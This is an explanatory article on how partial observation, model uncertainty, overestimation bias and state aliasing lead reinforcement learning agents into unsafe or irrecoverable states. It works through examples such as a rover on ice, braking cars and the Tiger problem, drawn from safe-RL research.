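# How uncertainty and partial observation lead reinforcement learning agents into unsafe states

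## States, observations and what makes a transition unsafe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent may be a robot, the control software of a car or a program that recommends medical treatment. When it acts, its surroundings (the environment) change in response, and it receives a number (the reward) that scores the result. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour towards the actions that brought higher rewards.

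An agent's errors do little harm in a board game, but elsewhere they can hurt people. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the examples of a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient whose blood glucose spikes. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning try to keep agents out of such states both during and after training. Much of the difficulty is that the agent may not know what its action will lead to, or what state its surroundings are in before it acts.

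### A decision problem in which the agent sees everything

The standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. A state is the full condition of the environment at one moment. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for that action. Both depend only on the present state and action, so knowing how the environment reached its present state does not improve predictions of what comes next. This is called the Markov property. Transitions in an MDP can be highly random, but the agent always observes which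 state it is in.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. In an MDP it can simply assign an action to each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. Value therefore satisfies an equation that looks one step ahead and then refers back to itself:

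V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that discounting amounts to assuming that the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. Discounting shrinks future penalties as well as future rewards. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for a disaster 100 steps away counts for about 37% of what it would if the disaster happened now.

Suppose a rover stands at the edge of a frozen lake. It can walk round, for a reward of 0, or try to cross. The reward for crossing is +1 if the ice is sound and −20 if the ice is weak, because the rover falls in. The ice is weak with probability 0.2. If the rover could see the ice, it would cross on sound ice and walk round on weak ice, for an average reward of 0.8 per trip without falling in.

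### Observations and beliefs

Few agents can observe the full state of their environment. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of what learning algorithms can provably achieve, gives two examples: a medical system receives symptoms and laboratory results but not the underlying disease state, and a dialogue agent receives a user's words but not the intent behind them. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot in a large office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and one floor looks much like another.

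The model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It keeps all four parts of the MDP and adds a set of observations and an observation function O(o | s′), the probability of receiving observation o when the environment has arrived in state s′. (In the general form, this probability may also depend on the action.) The rover's ice sensor, for example, reads "sound" with probability 0.9 on sound ice and 0.3 on weak ice.

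Even the best policy that treats the latest observation as the state can perform arbitrarily badly, because states that call for different actions may look identical (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994, *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*). Suppose the rover crosses whenever its sensor reads "sound". In 72 trips out of 100, the ice is sound, the reading is right and the rover earns +1. In 6 trips, the ice is weak, the reading is wrong and the rover falls in. The average reward is 0.72 − 1.20 = −0.48 per trip, which is worse than never crossing.

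To do better, the agent has to use its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far. Instead of storing this history, which grows without limit, the agent can keep a belief, which is a probability b(s) for each state s the environment might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that if the belief is computed correctly, the agent could learn nothing more about the present state from further details of the past. A policy for a POMDP can therefore assign actions to beliefs.

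The update after each step follows from Bayes' rule. For every possible new state s′, the agent adds up the ways of getting there: the old probability of each state s times the chance that the action leads from s to s′. It then multiplies the result by the probability that s′ would produce the observation just received. Finally it rescales all the numbers so that they sum to 1. In symbols, with ∝ meaning "proportional to":

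b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. When the agent tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west, unless a wall at the end of the corridor blocks it. The agent starts with a probability of one third for each of the non-goal cells. After one move east without seeing the goal, it assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to cells one, two and four. After a second such move, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although the agent has seen only identical cells, it now has good reason to think it is at the eastern end. It can never fully rule out the other two cells, because any move might have failed.

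The rover's calculation is shorter because reading the sensor does not change the ice, so the sum reduces to the old belief. Before the reading, the probability of weak ice is 0.2. After one reading of "sound", weak ice gets the weight 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and sound ice gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Dividing by the total weight gives weak ice a probability of 0.06 / 0.78, or about 0.077.

If the ice is weak with probability p, crossing earns (1 − p) − 20p = 1 − 21p on average, which beats walking round only when p is below 1/21, about 0.048. The odds that the ice is sound are now twelve to one, so p is about 0.077 and the rover should walk round, even though the ice is probably sound. This is why Kaelbling and colleagues reject acting on the most probable state alone, because the agent has to take its own degree of uncertainty into account. If the rover stops to take a second reading, the result might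 lower p enough to justify crossing.

Planning with exact beliefs takes a lot of computation. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that planning in a general POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Without further assumptions, the data needed for learning can grow with the space of possible beliefs, which is exponentially large. Most practical agents therefore approximate the belief, and the approximation can omit the detail that distinguishes a safe action from a harmful one.

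### Three sources of uncertainty

So far, the rover's only problem is that it cannot observe the current state of the ice. Two other kinds of uncertainty are easy to add to this example.

Suppose weak ice held on half of all crossings. Even a rover that had identified the ice as weak with certainty could not predict whether it was about to fall. This uncertainty, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from chance in the environment, so more data cannot remove it.

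Suppose instead that the sensor was poorly measured, and its makers believe it reports weak ice as sound 15% of the time when the true figure is 30%. After one reading of "sound", the rover computes a probability of 0.04 for weak ice, which is below the threshold, so it crosses. It calculated correctly from a wrong error rate, and it cannot detect the error from the resulting belief. Ignorance of how the environment works is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty about which transition and reward functions of the MDP are the true ones from aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness within those functions.

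Ignorance of the present state fits neither description neatly. Some researchers count sensor noise as aleatoric because it is random, but the rover can reduce its doubt about the ice by looking again. Even a perfect model of the lake, built from a thousand winters of data, would not reduce that doubt. Separating the three kinds of uncertainty is useful because each calls for a different response: a safety margin for chance, more data for ignorance of how the environment works, and another look (or more memory) for ignorance of the state. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, has published a list that includes a fourth kind, uncertainty about how others will respond. A single-agent model treats other drivers or pedestrians as part of the environment, so uncertainty about them falls under the other three.

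### Safe now, but past saving

The designer can usually name the obvious states the agent should avoid, such as contact between a car and a wall. These are called unsafe states. Listing them is never enough by itself, because some states that are not on the list lead to unsafe ones whatever the agent does next. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with two cars approaching a pedestrian. The first can still slow down in time, while the second will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. The first car's state is recoverable, meaning that at least one policy can still avoid unsafe states for good. The second car's state is irrecoverable, even though it is still safe because the car hasn't hit anyone yet.

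The boundary is easy to calculate for a car heading towards a fixed obstacle, an example used in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The car chooses its braking every 0.1 seconds and can slow down by at most 10 metres per second every second. The state consists of the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. Full braking from speed v takes v²/20 metres, so the state is recoverable only if d is at least that large. The car therefore needs 5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and 20 metres to stop from 20 metres per second.

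Suppose that car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall, and the agent starts to brake 15 metres away. It brakes as hard as the car allows but still hits the wall one second later, at 10 metres per second. The decisive error was to pass the 20-metre mark at full speed, a quarter of a second before braking began and 1.25 seconds before the crash. The agent made about a dozen more decisions after that, but none could have prevented the collision. An engineer who looked for the fault at the moment of impact would not find it, because the agent was by then braking correctly.

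Yang and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a controller that replans at every step but plans only five steps ahead. Its reward favoured gentle braking, and with such a short horizon it braked too late. A few steps into the run it was braking as hard as it could, but a collision was already unavoidable. When it planned ten steps ahead, the controller stayed safe from almost every starting state where a collision was physically avoidable.

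Learning from penalties runs into the same delay. Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation follows at most H steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state, and they charge a penalty C at every step from the violation onwards. They prove that the best policy will always choose safe actions over unsafe ones if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, a delay of 10 steps requires a penalty of only about 0.11 per step. At 100 steps the figure is 1.7, and at 500 it is about 151. The longer the gap between the error and the accident, the larger the penalty needed to make an optimal agent care about it. The proof covers deterministic environments, and the designer has to know a bound on the delay.

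The faster a vehicle is moving, the farther it can be from an obstacle and still be unable to avoid it. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, built a filter that corrects a planner's commands for a simulated racing car. When training the filter, they counted a state as safe only if at least one emergency manoeuvre within the limits of the brakes and steering would still avoid a collision. On 200 new track layouts, the planner alone had 12 unsafe runs and the filtered planner had none. Because they compared the planner with and without the filter, the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the stricter definition of safety.

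The word "safe" has different meanings in this literature. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a state is safe if failure has not yet happened, even if it has become inevitable. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024), a state is safe only if the agent can still avoid failure from there. Other works call such recoverable states "viable" and the set of all of them the "viability kernel". The required certainty also varies. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires a policy that avoids failure at all times with probability 1, whereas *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* accepts a high probability over a limited number of steps. The looser requirement is useful when every action carries some small risk, because the strict one may then leave no recoverable states.

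A state is recoverable if some policy could avoid failure from it, but the agent's own policy may still fail there. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) therefore defines a separate safe set for each policy, containing the states from which that policy stays safe. Early in training this set can be small. In the braking task of Yang and colleagues, a policy trained for 10 rounds still crashed from fast starting states in which a better policy would have stopped. After 10,000 rounds, its safe set had grown close to the maximum.

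### Unsafe transitions

An unsafe transition is a step into an unsafe state, or out of the recoverable states. The car made one when it passed the 20-metre mark at full speed. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an action "kernel-preserving" if it keeps the next state recoverable whatever disturbance occurs. Under the strict definition of recoverability, every recoverable state has at least one such action. A disturbance alone therefore can't push an agent out of the recoverable states. The agent must also have taken an action that wasn't kernel-preserving when one that was kernel-preserving was available.

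That result guarantees only that the right action exists. An agent with partial observation may be unable to tell which action it is. If a car's sensor returns distance but not speed, then at 20 metres from the wall the agent receives the same observation whether it has ample room to stop or must brake immediately. Braking is safe in both cases, just as walking round is safe for the rover on any ice. An agent can check whether an action is safe in every state that its history leaves possible (the belief support). If it takes such an action, it may lose reward but stays safe.

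Sometimes no single action is safe in every state consistent with the agent's observations. In thick fog, for example, a car may have a stationary lorry just ahead or a fast one close behind. The car must brake in the first case, but braking causes a crash in the second. Each state is recoverable, because a driver who knew which one was real could escape, but the agent does not know.

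## How agents reach unsafe states even when they can see the state

A reinforcement learning agent can know exactly where everything is and still crash, because it may not know what its actions will do. A driver who can see a lorry clearly can respond correctly, but the agent has to learn the effects of its actions by trying them.

### Exploring without losing the way back

Most exploration algorithms give the agent extra reward for trying actions whose effects it does not yet know well. The guarantees behind these algorithms usually assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually undo every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that this assumption fails for most physical systems. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot fly back to its launch pad.

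They made the ability to return a requirement instead. Suppose that someone may recall the agent to its home state s₀ at a random time T, when it has reached some state S_T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that satisfies

E[ Pr(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T) ] ≥ δ

The average E accounts for both chance in the environment and the agent's uncertainty about the environment's rules. Moldovan and Abbeel express this uncertainty as a probability for each possible transition function. Recoverability, by contrast, requires only that a suitable policy exists, even if the agent cannot identify it.

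In one of their examples, an environment has two equally likely versions, and the way back from state B runs through a different passage in each. A way back exists in both, but an agent at B would have to guess which passage to take. The definition therefore requires a single return policy that works well across all the versions.

Planning with the average of the versions doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an agent's only exit is a door that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so the chance of ten failures in a row is less than one in a thousand. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of being trapped for good. Averaging has turned uncertainty about the door (epistemic uncertainty) into randomness in each attempt (aleatoric uncertainty), so the agent plans as if it could almost certainly get out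 by trying repeatedly.

Checking the requirement exactly is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by showing that a general method for checking it would also solve 3SAT, a logic puzzle that no known method solves in time that grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "X or Y or not Z", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. In the proof, each clause becomes a stage on the agent's way home, with three rooms side by side, one for each term. The agent can leave a room only if that room's term is true, and it considers every assignment equally likely.

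Suppose the agent goes straight from home to the far end and waits there. It has some chance of getting back only if at least one assignment opens a room at every stage, that is, if the puzzle has a solution. Judging whether even this simple plan has any chance of a safe return is therefore as hard as 3SAT.

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this difficulty by using a stricter test that a computer can run quickly. It uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure of a transition's outcome. The test never overestimates the chance of return, but it can underestimate it. In one example the true chance is 0.8 and the test gives only 0.6, so a designer who requires 0.7 would rule out an acceptable move.

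A test of the method used a simulated rover exploring a real elevation map of Mars, 2 kilometres by 1. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater it could never leave. An explorer with no safety constraint soon got stuck in one. Over 15,000 steps, it reduced the uncertainty of the map (measured as entropy) by 3,214 units. With the safety requirement δ set at 0.98, the reduction was 7,680 units, and with δ at 0.70 it was 35,975. A planner that applied the 0.98 requirement to the averaged model did as badly as the unconstrained one.

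The safety constraint increased how much the rover learned, because a stranded rover learns little more. Planning took about 5.9 seconds per step with δ at 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds without the constraint. With δ at 1, the rover could not explore at all. The rover always knew which square of the map it was on, so it was uncertain only about the terrain.

### Averages that allow disasters

An agent that has learned every probability correctly may still choose a dangerous action. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that earns 1 extra unit of reward per trip, but one shortcut trip in 1,000 ends in a collision with a penalty of 500. The average penalty is 0.5 per trip, which leaves a net gain of 0.5, so a policy that maximises expected reward always takes the shortcut.

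Small risks add up quickly. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An agent that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

The designer could raise the penalty above 1,000 so that the shortcut is no longer worth taking, but the robot would still have to discover the risk. After 500 trips, there is a 61% chance that it has had no collisions, in which case it would estimate the risk as zero from its own experience. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) note in *CBF-RL*, a study of safety filters for robots, that rare collisions give a policy little to learn from and make training slow and unstable.

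Constrained training keeps harm separate from reward. The environment returns a cost C as well as a reward R, and the algorithm looks for the policy that earns the most reward while satisfying

E[ Σₜ γ^t C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ χ

where χ is the most cost the designer will allow per episode (one run of the task). Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, describe this as a soft constraint, because it applies only to the expected cost. Suppose that each collision costs 1, that χ is 0.1 and that there is no discounting. A policy that collides once in every ten episodes complies. So does a policy that has 99 clean episodes and then ten collisions in the hundredth.

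Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ at 0.99, a policy that crashed at step 500 of every episode would have an expected cost of only 0.0066.

The usual training method also tends to use up the allowance. It penalizes each unit of cost, raising the penalty while the average cost is above χ and lowering it while the average is below. When a policy has allowance to spare, the penalty therefore falls, and the policy can accept more risk in exchange for reward.

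Setting χ to zero does forbid single failures. Costs can't be negative, so their average is zero only if harm has no chance of occurring. But if every action carries some risk, no policy can meet that limit. A finite number of trials also can't confirm that a policy meets it. For example, a policy with a 0.3% chance of a collision in each episode has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without one.

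A limit on the probability of any violation during a run is closer to what most designers want. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, require the whole run of K steps to stay safe with at least a chosen probability. This is demanding, because an agent that must keep its chance of failure below 5% over 1,000 steps can take a risk of only about 1 in 20,000 at each step.

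### Why the highest estimate is often too high

The robot's calculation assumed correct values, but an agent has only estimates. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards a target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

This is the reward just received plus the discounted value of whichever next action looks best.

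Suppose the next state offers two actions that are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is on average 0.5 too high, because it is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 only when both are too low. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) traces this bias to using the same table of estimates to select the action and to evaluate it.

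The bias is worst where the agent has little data. Suppose an agent can take a familiar main road worth 2, or a side track leading to ten possible manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre is worth 0 on average, but the results of single attempts have a standard deviation of 10. If the agent averages four attempts at each manoeuvre, the ten averages have a typical error of 5, and the highest of them will be about 7.7 on average, so the agent usually prefers the side track. After 400 attempts at each, the typical error is 0.5 and the highest average is about 0.8, so the agent prefers the main road.

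Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, proved a general result for a similar layout. With k actions, N samples of each and noise of standard deviation σ, the bias that reaches the junction is at least

γσ √( ln k / (π N ln 2) )

Four times as much data only halves this bound. Dangerous states are often among those with the least data, because a cautious agent stays away from them and a crash ends the episode.

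Overestimation bias can arise even when rewards are not random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted a separate curve for each of ten actions to exact values at a sample of states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves lay above the true value. More flexible curves passed through every sampled value but had larger errors between them, which increased the overestimates.

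Overestimates can change which action ranks highest because their size differs between actions, and each update passes the errors back to earlier states. An equal overestimate for every action would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. In several Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that the network's value estimates rose far above the rewards its policy earned. In games with extreme overestimates, they found that scores fell as the estimates rose. They distinguish these overestimates from the deliberate optimism of an exploration bonus, which applies to actions the algorithm treats as uncertain. The overestimates appear only after an update, when the algorithm treats the value as known.

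Their remedy was to select the next action with one set of estimates and evaluate it with another. This brought the estimates much closer to the true values and raised the scores. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial fix, and Döring and colleagues warn that separating the two steps can cause severe underestimation instead.

In *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, Soffair and Katz (2026) train several value estimators, called critics, then take the lowest estimate and subtract a penalty proportional to the spread among the critics. At the best setting, this raised average reward by about 18.5% for one standard algorithm and 18.8% for another. They measured reward rather than accidents, so the result shows better estimates but not necessarily safer behaviour.

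For an agent that also estimates future cost, the dangerous error is underestimation. If it chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost, it favours actions whose danger it has underestimated. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) addresses this by deliberately overestimating the probability of failure. Bethell and colleagues found that this can inflate the estimated cost almost everywhere. If all actions look equally dangerous, the estimates can't guide the policy towards safety.

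The Uncertain Safety Critic method adds the most caution where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. It measures uncertainty by how strongly a training example could shift the critic's parameters. On a simulated car task with scattered hazards, it cut the error in the slope of the cost map by 83% compared with an ordinary safety critic.

The 2026 conference version of *Safe But Not Sorry* also illustrates the weakness of average-cost limits. Agents using the new critic had a lower average cost than an unconstrained agent in all six tasks, but exceeded the designer's limit in four. In one button-pressing task, the cost was 6.32 against a limit of 5. An agent using an ordinary safety critic stayed within that limit, averaging 4.04, but earned less than a third of the reward.

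The new critic itself caused a negligible loss of reward in most tasks, but in a running task with a speed limit it cut the reward by about a third while lowering the average cost from 21.82 to 0.20. The method assumes the state is known, and Bethell and colleagues leave partial observation to future work.

### Drift into unfamiliar states

A bad estimate does harm only if the agent reaches the state it concerns, and small errors and disturbances can take it there. Suppose a car's policy has trained almost entirely within 20 centimetres of the centre of its lane. In that zone, the policy halves the car's offset at every step while wind and bumps add 1 centimetre, so the offset settles at 2 centimetres. Farther out, where the policy has had little training, it steers so badly that the offset grows by 20% per step, plus the 1 centimetre from wind and bumps.

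A gust that pushes the car to an offset of 15 centimetres has no lasting effect. After a gust that pushes it to 25, the offset grows to 31, 38, 47, 57, 70 and then 85 centimetres, by which point the car has left its lane. Each error carries the car farther from familiar states, which makes the next error larger. A different policy could still have recovered the car at 25 centimetres. Test drives in calm weather would not have revealed the problem.

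Overestimation can make drift worse, because an agent that overvalues unfamiliar states will steer towards them. During training, the agent tends to correct the error by visiting those states, earning less than expected and lowering its estimates. It can do this only if it survives the visit and keeps learning. An agent whose policy is fixed after training cannot correct the error this way, and neither can one that learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Soffair and Katz note that value estimates are particularly unreliable for unfamiliar actions when the agent has little or no chance to interact with its environment.

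More training does not automatically fill the gaps in an agent's experience. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) measured how precisely they could bound a policy's probability of breaking a safety rule. They used a barrier certificate, a function that marks out the states from which the policy is likely to stay safe. They sampled 1,000 runs and drew a strict boundary and a lenient one. States between the two are "tentatively unsafe" because the sampled runs do not show whether the policy is safe there.

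The agent then had a second period of training, starting from initial states that tended to lead into this doubtful zone. The bounds on the probability of a violation narrowed from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18 for a simulated four-legged robot, and from 0.21–0.48 to 0.10–0.15 for a pole balanced on a moving cart. The same amount of ordinary training left the robot's bounds at 0.20–0.45, and adding random disturbances left them at 0.12–0.51, so the choice of starting states mattered more than the amount of training. Performance suffered little, with average reward within 0.02 of the best competing method on a scale from 0 to 1.

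The upper bounds of 0.15 and 0.18 would still be alarming for a real vehicle. The guarantee also assumes that every run starts safely and that the sampled runs resemble those after deployment. If winds are stronger after deployment than during training, the car may drift into states the certificate does not cover. The agents in these experiments received images, but the mathematics treats those images as the state itself.

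### Guards that rely on a visible state

A safety filter can stop drift directly by replacing a dangerous action before the agent carries it out. Yang, Werner and colleagues use a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of danger. For a robot moving among obstacles, h is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle. The filter allows a velocity v only if

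∇h · v ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the gap changes. If α is 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from an obstacle may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and at half a metre the limit is half a metre per second. If the policy outputs a faster velocity, the filter replaces it with the closest velocity that meets the condition.

They used the filter during training, then tested the learned policy in 1,000 random layouts, counting a run as a success if the robot reached its goal.

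| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy trained with the filter alone did worse without it than a policy that had never had one. A missing incentive explains this better than drift does. The filter corrected the policy's bad proposals, and without the safety reward nothing in training discouraged the policy from making them. Drift is a possible explanation because the filter kept the robot away from collisions, so the policy never learned to handle the states close to them. But the policy trained with both the filter and the safety reward had the same protection, and it succeeded in 92.7% of layouts without the filter.

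When the filter was removed at test time, agents trained with both the filter and the safety reward did less than one percentage point better than agents trained with the safety reward alone. The gap grew to about four points (91.7% against 87.6%) when training and testing included random disturbances. Keeping the filter on during testing prevented most of the remaining failures without visibly reducing success.

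The filter needs a hand-written barrier function and the positions of the robot and every obstacle. Yang, Werner and colleagues removed the filter from their real humanoid robot partly because a physical robot's estimates of its state are noisy. The robot walked around obstacles and climbed stairs without it, but the failures in simulation show that a policy's training does not guarantee safety.

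Ma and colleagues' conformal reachability method checks a policy ahead of time and does not require known dynamics. They first train a model to predict the next state. They then compare its predictions with 1,000 real runs to find error margins wide enough to contain the whole run about 90% of the time. For each new starting state, they predict the path and surround each predicted state with its margin. If no margin touches an unsafe state, the starting state passes the check.

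For the pole on a cart, their policy kept a high certified probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the five rival methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. Since each step lasts 0.05 seconds, the comparison is between 2.5 seconds and 1 second. The certified probability also has a ceiling. With N test starts, of which a share p pass, the guaranteed probability of safety is

( p − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ) ) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

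Here α is the 10% of runs that the margins may miss, and δ is the 5% chance that the test starts were unrepresentative. With the 2,000 starts that Ma and colleagues used, a perfect score gives a lower bound of only about 0.83 on the probability of safety. The true probability may be much higher, but this calculation cannot rule out failure in about one run in six.

How much the added safety reduced reward depended on the task. In a simulated running task, two rival methods earned more reward but were less safe. In one drone task, the method was safer and also earned more reward. Two rival methods also received strong safety guarantees with drones, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still, which earned close to the minimum reward.

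Ma and colleagues assume that the agent observes the state perfectly, and they call this the most important problem left open. Their method calculates a path from the true starting state and adds margins along it for prediction errors. If the agent mistakes one starting state for another, it adds those margins to the wrong path.

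## Different situations that look the same, and memory that fails to separate them

An agent is most likely to mistake one state for another when both give it the same input. Researchers call this aliasing. During training, the learning algorithm cannot tell these states apart, so it averages what happened in them. After training, the agent has to respond to them in the same way, even if an action that is safe in one is fatal in another.

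Poor sensors are only one reason an agent may confuse different situations. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety problems in learned models of environments, adds that the agent's own model may lose the feature that matters through compression, or the agent may fail to connect what it observes now with what it observed earlier.

### Averaging over states that look alike

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) shows the effect of averaging in a modified version of Kaelbling and colleagues' Tiger problem. A door labelled Left opens onto a room with a treasure, and a door labelled Right opens onto a room with a tiger. An agent outside can enter the room in front of it or switch to the other door. Once inside, it can't leave, and it receives a reward of 1 per step in the treasure room and 0 in the tiger's room.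 Both rooms are dark, so the agent receives the observation "Dark" in either. Each run is equally likely to start at either door or in either room.

The door labels give the agent all the information it needs to choose well. Only the two rooms look alike, and the agent has nothing left to decide once it enters one, so aliasing might seem harmless here.

Suppose a policy always enters, and the discount factor is 0.9. Starting at the treasure door, the agent receives no reward on the first step and a reward of 1 on every later step, for a value of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The value at the tiger's door is 0.

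A one-step learning method such as Q-learning does not wait to see those later rewards. It relies instead on its discounted estimate for the next observation. Half of the agent's time in the dark is spent with the treasure, so the average reward there is 0.5 per step, and the estimates settle at

V(Dark) = 0.5 + 0.9 × V(Dark), so V(Dark) = 5

V(Left) = 0 + 0.9 × V(Dark) = 4.5

V(Right) = 0 + 0.9 × V(Dark) = 4.5

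The two doors now look equally good. Lambrechts and colleagues call the gap between such estimates and the true values the aliasing bias.

The bias also changes what the agent does. At the tiger's door, swapping and then entering has an estimated value of 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, which is less than the 4.5 for entering at once. An agent that acts on these estimates walks in to the tiger. With the true values, swapping would be worth 8.1 and entering 0.

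In this version, the tiger only withholds reward. If it instead gave a reward of −0.5 per step, the average reward in the dark would be 0.25, and both doors would have an estimated value of 2.25. The true value of the tiger's door would be −4.5, so the agent would expect a gain from a door that leads to a loss.

More experience does not correct the error. If the agent is with the treasure for a fraction p of its time in the dark, the original version estimates 10p for the dark and 9p for each door. An agent that usually picks the treasure door therefore raises its estimate for the tiger's door as well. More generally, the error bound of Lambrechts and colleagues has one term that shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/4) as the number of updates K grows, and an aliasing term that does not depend on K. The aliasing term depends on the distance between the belief the agent could compute from its full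 history and the one it can compute from what it has kept. Giving the value estimator the true state during training removes this term.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) had already proved in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that one-step learning converges to averages of this kind. They also noted that methods which look further ahead can do better. If the agent in the Tiger problem adds up ten steps of actual reward before using its estimate for the dark, it values the treasure door at about 7.3 and the tiger's door at about 1.7. Adding up the rewards from the whole run gives the true values of 9 and 0, but these totals are usually noisier and need more data.

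### Choosing one response for several states

Better value estimates don't help when the agent has to choose an action in the aliased states themselves. Singh and colleagues built a small example with two actions, A and B, and two states that produce the same observation. In one state, A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while B gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, the effects of A and B are swapped.

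An agent without memory that always takes A earns R at most once, and then loses R at every step. An agent that chooses its action by coin toss averages zero. The table gives the total discounted reward with R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Sees the state | 10 |
| Alternates between A and B | at least 8 |
| Tosses a coin at every step | 0 on average |
| Always takes the same action | −8 at best |

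Singh and colleagues point out that raising R widens every gap in this table without limit, so a policy based only on the latest observation can do arbitrarily badly. An MDP always has an optimal policy that takes the same action each time it is in a given state. With hidden states and no memory, the best policy may have to randomize. Alternating between actions does better still, but it requires the agent to remember which action it took last.

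Tossing a coin works in this example because a wrong guess wastes only one step and the agent can guess again. It works badly when one option is lethal. The car in fog has either a stationary lorry just ahead or a fast one close behind. If the lorry is ahead with probability 0.9, always braking leads to a crash in 10% of such fogs, while tossing a coin between braking and driving on leads to a crash in 50%. The chance of surviving ten such fogs is 35% for the car that always brakes and about 0.1% for the car that tosses a coin.

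Randomizing protects against the worst case, since it gives the car an even chance wherever the lorry is. But a randomizing memoryless policy can't guarantee safety if no fixed one can. If a randomizing policy never reaches an unsafe state, then every action it might pick must be safe whenever it might pick it. The agent could therefore always pick the same one of those actions for each observation and be just as safe.

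Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, cite a proof that finding even the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. They also note that Q-learning may never converge in very simple problems with hidden states. The value of an observation depends on how often each state produces it, and that frequency changes whenever the policy does.

### What memory keeps and what it loses

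The obvious remedy is to give the agent memory. Peshkin and colleagues describe a cart that must drive along a track to a loading point and back to an unloading point. The cart can't observe whether it is loaded, so at any point along the track the outward and return journeys look the same. One bit of memory solves the problem. The cart sets the bit when it unloads, clears it when it loads, and reads it to choose its direction.

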